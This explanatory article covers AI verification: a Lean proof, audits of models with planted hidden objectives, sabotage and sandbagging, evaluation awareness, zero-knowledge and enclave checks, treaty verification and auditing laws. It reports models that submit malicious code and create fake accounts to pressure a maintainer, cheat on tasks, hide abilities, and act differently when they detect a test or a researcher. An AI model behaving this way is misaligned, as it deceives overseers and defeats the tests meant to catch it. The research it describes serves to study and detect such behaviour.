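On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the 17-million-line proof with Claude. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, so the company had a strong interest in the proof being right. Volunteers certified it as correct within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

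They could do this because Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is computer code. The hypothesis states that if the zeta function ζ(*s*) = 0 for a complex number *s* other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is exactly ½. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted axioms to this statement, and each step must follow one of a small, fixed set of rules. A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Checking a step doesn't require the genius or enormous computer that finding the proof may take, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the step.

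The volunteers had to establish four things. The statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem it proved had to match Mathlib's statement exactly, which two separate programs confirmed. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers, had to accept every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files himself, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the check.

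Some trust is still needed, because a kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, writes that AI agents have become very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both, under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Older checkers by other people also accepted Alpöge's proof, which Claude helped to find, and the official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof. An error would have had to get past all of them, so using con-leche on Alpöge's proof is less circular than it looks. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

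Checking a proof by computer doesn't establish that the statement proved is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A human expert would notice this when the code is two lines long. But the statement of one recently formalised theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. And of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

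Mathematicians became certain of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood why it was true. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 claims that it didn't prove. This gives reason to hope that people could verify an AI system that nobody understands.

### Why "this system is safe" has no such proof

To prove that an AI system is safe, someone would first have to specify which harms count, to whom, in what circumstances and with what probability. This is hard because the same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else, so an exact definition would have to describe the reader as well as the text. No library contains a definition of harm that experts have vetted. A definition with a gap would be like the misstated Fermat theorem, except that the error might be much harder to see.

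Narrower statements can be exact, such as that a model never produces a particular sequence of words. Nobody can check this by trying every prompt, because a prompt of only 20 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Researchers have proved statements of this kind for small networks by calculating limits on what each layer can output. The limits get looser with every layer, and for the largest models they are too loose to be useful.

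A proof would also apply only to the system it describes. A deployed model uses other software, has users its developers didn't foresee, and may soon be updated.

The software around a model is a better candidate for proof, because it often has an exact specification, as con-leche did. For example, if a program is meant to stop an agent from sending files outside the company, developers could try to prove that it blocks every such request. The proof wouldn't show that the agent does no damage with the permissions it has. Evaluators have to search for faults of that kind, and how much they learn from finding none depends on how well they search.

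### Auditors against planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well audits detect hidden flaws by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, including by exploiting the graders' known mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and all three could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. This result is consistent with access making the difference, but one team without that access is too few to show that it did.

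Auditors do well when nobody has tried to hide the flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic that mixed three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated and summarised about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the models, and he got all five right. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, some of which included explicit statements of intent to sabotage, and the auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A company that published only average scores could conceal such evidence without meaning to.

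In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by Taylor, Black and colleagues for the British AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to sandbag, meaning to hide abilities during a test, and gave harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious. A second team tried to tell the two kinds apart but misclassified most of the models, even after it was allowed to retrain them. Retraining brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a model is sandbagging, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do.

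In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 AI models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

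The averages combine very different results, depending on how the flaw was planted. The best tool worked in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the flaw from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a naturally flawed model would resemble. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

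In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had started with 13 and dropped six in which the planted behaviour didn't appear often or clearly enough. They set the criteria in advance, and the screening makes sense for a first test, but it can exclude flaws that seldom appear, which are the ones auditors most need to find.

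A detection rate from one of these experiments can't be applied directly to a new commercial model. Planted flaws are narrow and may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident across a long training run, though nobody is trying to hide most accidental faults.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may itself hide things if it can detect that it is being tested. Engineers don't have to program this evaluation awareness, as they did with Volkswagen's test-detecting software, because a model that is good at inferring its circumstances can also infer that it is being tested.

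In July 2026 the British institute was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The institute then rebuilt the episode as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

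The institute's October report found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Better training and recognition of the test would both produce the same test result. Better training would be good news, but if the models merely recognised the test, their behaviour in it would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

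Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's investigation linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined the effect in a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned a test of its behaviour. Its predecessor cheated in 57 and 53 percent of attempts, respectively.

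Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August, Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, published *User awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The study tested Claude on the same tasks under 280 user identities, including 70 well-known people in AI. For those 70, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers a little more harshly. The largest shifts were for safety researchers. Claude was noticeably less suspicious of borderline requests from one of them than from ordinary users. It mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in only about 1 percent of its written reasoning, so a monitor who read the reasoning would usually have missed the effect.

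These shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. They matter because the people who evaluate AI models are often the same people the models respond to differently, so their evaluations may not show how the models behave with everyone else.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when unsafe models can recognise the test. In the earlier example, 10 percent of products are unsafe, a test catches 60 percent of those, and a pass lowers the risk to 4.5 percent. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, it catches only 30 percent of them, and the risk after a pass is 7.6 percent. If they always recognise it, a pass is no evidence of safety. Bad behaviour is more informative than a pass. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation,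 since a model that mistakes reality for a simulation could do real damage.

### How much access evaluators need

Evaluators who see only a model's answers have few ways to tell whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they therefore need to look inside the model. Its best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the share of cases in which the model took covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this experiment without the company's help, because ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning.

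Written reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined a preview version of Mythos, the model mentioned a possible test in 0.8 percent of cases, while its internal activity showed signs of recognising one in a further 6.5 percent. Apollo wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as their own evaluators had, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from this rule, but the principle seems fair, because someone checking a company's conclusion will probably need any method the company needed to reach it.

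The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls only for "appropriate" access, which can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make this more definite.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
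| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access, including internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

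The time available for testing also matters. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 hours of work on five models and still reached the wrong conclusion about most of them.

AuditBench complicates the case for the highest level of access. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse overall than the best black-box tools, and one that was supposed to make the models more honest mainly led the agent to pursue problems that didn't exist. This doesn't refute Apollo, because the benchmark wasn't designed to measure the effect of evaluation awareness, but it does show that evaluators can have access they don't yet know how to use. The tools that did best were black-box only in a loose sense, because they required more access than a chat window allows. One made the model continue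 raw text outside the format of a conversation, and another supplied the first words of the model's reply.

Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks with precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. Another approach is to let the evaluator confirm a fact about the model without seeing the model.

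### Proving a fact about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

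With an AI model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company puts the model's weights and some random padding through a hash function and publishes the result. This commits it to one model, because any change to the weights would change the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
2. The company and the evaluator agree on a claim that a computer can settle, for example that the committed model refuses at least 950 of 1,000 specified requests, as judged by a specified program.
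3. The company runs the test and rewrites the whole calculation, including the hash, as a very long list of simple equations. It then encodes these in polynomials (sums of powers of a variable, such as *x*³ − 3*x* + 2) and commits itself to them.
4. The evaluator picks points at random, and the company has to give the polynomials' values there. If it cheated anywhere in the calculation, the values will almost certainly fail to fit together.

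The evaluator needs to check only a few points because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the evaluator chooses at random from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false calculation goes undetected with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰. The company also mixes random terms into the polynomials so that the values it discloses don't reveal the weights.

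The evaluator no longer has to trust the company's arithmetic, but the proof doesn't show that the 1,000 requests were well chosen, that the company hadn't trained the model to refuse exactly those, or that customers are using the committed model. To show the last of these, the company would have to prove that the committed model produced every answer it sends customers, which takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Some proof systems also rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, and the NSA's December warning is a reason to prefer systems that need only hash functions.

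Secure hardware is much faster but requires more trust. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for that key. The company sends its weights to the chip and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted so that neither party sees the other's secrets. The chip decrypts them only in a protected area, called a secure enclave, and runs a test program that both sides have read. It then signs the result together with a hash of the program, and the evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

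She has to trust the manufacturer and the physical chip, which is usually in a building owned by the company she is checking. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. It required physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. A company that is concerned about its reputation may not try this during an audit, and cameras and seals would make it harder. Charnock and colleagues expect that both kinds of tool must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

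### Checking a rival state

A government would try if it thought its rival was using the chips to hide a forbidden project. It would also worry that the rival's inspectors were spies, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Most proposals for an agreement between such governments would limit computing power, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories in the world can make. Chips resemble enriched uranium in being hard to produce, but unlike uranium they leave no traces that inspectors can collect by swabbing surfaces. The same chip can also run a permitted chatbot during the day and train a forbidden model at night, so inspectors have to find out both where the chips are and how they are being used.

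The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted the most detailed agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (common AI chips released in 2022) would have to keep it in a declared and monitored building.

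In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the banned 10²⁴. A declared data centre with 100,000 of them could break the agreement in about seven hours. Small hidden clusters are therefore a minor danger, at least until better training methods achieve more with the same computation. MIRI believes that its proposal would work if governments adopted it today, but concedes that they lack the political will. The proposal would also ban some research, which looks like the hardest part to verify because a new training method can be worked out on a whiteboard.

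Governments can already find the largest data centres. One with 100,000 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. But a thousand chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building. To find those, inspectors would have to compare factory output and customs records with the chips a country declares, and smuggled or long-forgotten chips would leave gaps in the count.

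Inspectors could use records of computation to learn what declared chips have been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and that developers log how they trained each model. An inspector reruns random parts of the log on a computer she trusts and checks whether the weights match the record. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the log, rerunning 22 random segments gives her a 90 percent chance of detecting it. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so she has to allow a margin of error, which a clever developer might exploit. She also needs to do the reruns somewhere that both governments trust.

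*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing the same violation, at least one would expose it 87.5 percent of the time. This is consistent with the survey's warning that a system is about as good as its weakest part, because several checks on one data centre strengthen one another, but the devices can't expose a violation at a site where none are installed. People might reveal such a site, just as Soviet scientists who defected described their country's biological weapons programme.

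| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | Available now |
| Factory, sales and customs records | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Available now, with gaps |
| Site visits, interviews and whistleblowers | Whether declarations fit what staff know | Familiar from arms control, but visits need consent |
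| Training logs with rerun samples | Whether a declared training run was as described | Possible in principle, untested between rivals |
| Monitoring devices and security features in chips | What the chips are used for, continuously | Years of design and hostile testing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs | Facts about a run, without revealing the model | Far too slow for the largest models |

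Baker and colleagues stress that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker. New chip features would also take years to spread, because the chips already in data centres lack them. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on the methods in the first three rows, which means counting chips and asking people questions.

The United States and China are not yet negotiating anything that would need such verification methods. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese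 account called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement mentioned this.

A channel for reporting AI incidents can be useful without inspectors, because each side has its own reasons to warn the other about an AI system that neither controls. A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions would be far harder to check than a limit on training. An inspector would have to watch commanders during a conflict, and even then she might see only an officer pressing a button to approve whatever the machine had recommended.

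## Laws and proposals for checking AI companies, compared with the evidence

Governments can check the AI companies on their own territory without a treaty, and a few have passed laws to do so. In 2026, legislators, executives and researchers proposed many more schemes. These laws and proposals differ in who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, what the public may read, who checks the auditor, and who can stop a deployment.

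### Laws already passed

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes well beyond the transparency laws in California and New York. Under the Act, audits begin on 1 January 2028 for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor checks every year whether the company has followed the Act's rules, including its own framework.

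The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company set its own thresholds for danger. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied fully with a weak framework. TÜV relied on a similar distinction in the breast implant case, arguing that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants.

California does not require AI developers to undergo audits. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state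 law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The European Union's rules are older and apply to the models more directly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and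 order the company to withdraw the model.

### Proposals from researchers and companies

The most detailed proposal for auditing comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. For this they define four AI Assurance Levels:

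- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more unpublished information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
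- **AAL-3** would have auditors take even fewer of the company's claims for granted across its systems, staff and procedures. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either, and it is the level that rival governments would want before relying on a treaty.

The levels would help readers most by showing which audits are weak. Certificates from a two-week visit and a six-month investigation can look identical, and a published level would distinguish them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they would gain from a larger market.

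The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to authorise private verification bodies, which would compete to assess AI companies. Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the state Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier versions of the bill created a state commission to oversee the verification bodies. The commission would have written minimum standards based on the law and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards in August, so the state will now approve auditors without specifying how safe a system has to be.

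Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private nonprofit that oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them with its own staff and can expel them. Brokers fund it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board reported that staff had missed repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions.

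Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared AI to aviation in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or authorised private bodies would do the testing, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

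1. companies must assess the risks of their models;
2. outsiders must test the models and audit the companies;
3. evaluators must work inside the companies;
4. speed limits must prevent AI from improving itself without pause, for example by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one;
5. the government must be able to control the pace at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

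If a company has already been using a model for months to build its successor, a test before public release comes too late. The speed limits address this danger, which most of the other designs handle poorly.

### The federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

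The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with bipartisan support, and it would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, from Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

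None of the three is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take over both chambers in January and may push a bill through, but Stanton (2026) warns in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may not welcome it.

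### The designs side by side

The table leaves out the federal bills, which differ mainly in how the government could stop a model. The row on a finance-style body describes how FINRA treats stockbrokers.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | Who checks the auditor | Who can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The company | The company, whatever the result | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody | Nobody |
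| California laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, whatever the result | None | Details of registered auditors | A state agency, which can remove them | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Whoever commissions the evaluation | "Appropriate" access, and more for the Commission | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | The Commission can evaluate the model again | The Commission |
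| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on terms that prevent shopping around | The company, until someone finds a better system | Model internals, training, records and staff | A summary or redacted report | A body that can withdraw accreditation | Nobody directly |
| Finance-style body | The body sends its own staff | A levy on all members | Any records it demands | Penalties, but not routine examinations | The SEC | The body can suspend or expel a member |
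| Amodei's June plan | Left open | Left open | Enough to test for four dangers | Left open | The government inspects private testers | The government |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Illinois and California let the company choose and pay its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. Both states forbid any payment that depends on the result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. A lenient auditor whom the company keeps for ten years earns $20 million, while a strict one whom it replaces after the first audit earns $2 million, even though neither contract ties payment to the result.

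The evidence favours having someone other than the audited organisation choose the auditor. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest under a set of reforms that included random assignment, and Italian towns managed their money better after a lottery replaced the mayor's choice of auditor. A lottery would be awkward with so few qualified AI evaluators, but a regulator could appoint the evaluator and let the company object only if it could show a conflict of interest.

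Illinois could easily change who pays the auditors. The Act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the law, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. A finance-style body avoids this problem because its members can't stop paying it if they dislike an examination. But when there is only one examiner, its blind spots affect the whole industry.

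Rules about when auditors can work for the companies they audit also matter. An early draft of California's registry law barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law, as CalMatters summarises it, bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit is under way. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The final law also has a general ban on auditing with a conflict of interest, but a fixed waiting period is much easier to enforce.

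### What auditors see and what they can publish

Illinois gives auditors unredacted versions of everything the company has to publish, along with whatever else they reasonably need. But their task is to check compliance, so a company could argue that they don't reasonably need to test the model. The company can also make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

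The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much can be redacted under rules like these. Under the Act, even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted report. Drug regulators, by contrast, can reanalyse the data on individual patients. If the concern is trade secrets, the company could give officials the full report and the public the redacted one, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases.

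The Act's provisions for employees are stronger, and employees had the decisive evidence in several of the case histories. The Act protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. It also makes misleading the public about catastrophic risks illegal, which earlier voluntary commitments did not.

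### Checking the auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but nobody accredits them or examines their work. California will have a registry that the public can use to report misconduct. This is useful against notorious auditors, but outsiders who can't see the evidence will seldom know that an audit was bad. In Gujarat, all the auditors were certified, but their reports became reliable only when someone might repeat the measurements.

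Neither state requires backchecks. They would take little work for factual claims, such as whether the company ran a test when it said it did. Suppose an auditor approves 50 such claims without checking ten of them, and those ten are false. A second team that rechecks ten of the 50 at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, and such a body would be well suited to organising backchecks. The European Commission can already evaluate a model after an outside evaluator has done so, and these evaluations would serve the same purpose if the Commission chose models at random as well as when it suspected trouble.

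### Stopping a deployment

The Illinois Act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million takes in almost $10 million a week. If it breaks its framework to release a model one week early and keeps even half of that week's revenue, the fine can't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught, though it may still fear for its reputation. The EU's maximum fine rises with revenue, and would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

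The MONITOR Act is the federal bill closest to drug regulation, so inconclusive evidence would keep a model off the market. Under Amodei's June plan, such evidence would not be enough to block a model, because the government must first determine that the risk is unacceptable. Tests in this field often come out inconclusive, so the difference matters a great deal. But compulsory approval can delay benefits, as it did with drugs, and a regulator can abuse the power to withhold it. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and his company has reason to worry, since the Trump administration forced two of its models off the market in June. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger without giving the decision back to the company.

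Amodei's model for checking AI companies is the Federal Aviation Administration, which delegated much of its checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and wasn't told about problems with the plane. Authorised private testers would at least work for a different organisation from the company they check. They should also send their findings to the regulator and the company at the same time, whereas in Illinois the report goes to the company first.

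### When audits protect companies

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system could miss the most serious risks and ignore the harms that affect people most, while still giving companies something reassuring to show customers or courts.

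The nonprofit's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias. Its scope is so narrow that it has apparently done little to change employers' practices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell. Enforcement was also weak. The city had found one violation among 32 companies. The state comptroller's auditors (2025) reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

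California's law could have a similar effect in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A 2025 version would have given certified developers some legal protection against injury claims. The final wording is better, because a victim's lawyers can still show that the audit was superficial. But a jury may give a state-approved auditor's signature more weight than it deserves, especially as the state hasn't set any safety standard for the system itself.

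### The case against compulsory audits

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued against SB 813 in an August letter. It called it premature to approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should measure. It also noted that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors and required no independent test of their methods. It feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice if courts took them into account.

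The point about competence is a good one, and the evidence from Gujarat supports it, but it is a reason to test auditors more strictly. The alliance would instead have companies rely on risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies could carry out both themselves, so the public would again have to take their word.

Experts are scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls AI assessment an open technical and political problem and says that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. A law that suddenly required hundreds of audits would produce many poor ones. Illinois's law covers only a handful of companies and gives them until 2028. The 18 months between its signing and the first audits are a reasonable time to train auditors, but several generations of models could appear in that time.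 The law could have started sooner with simple factual checks.

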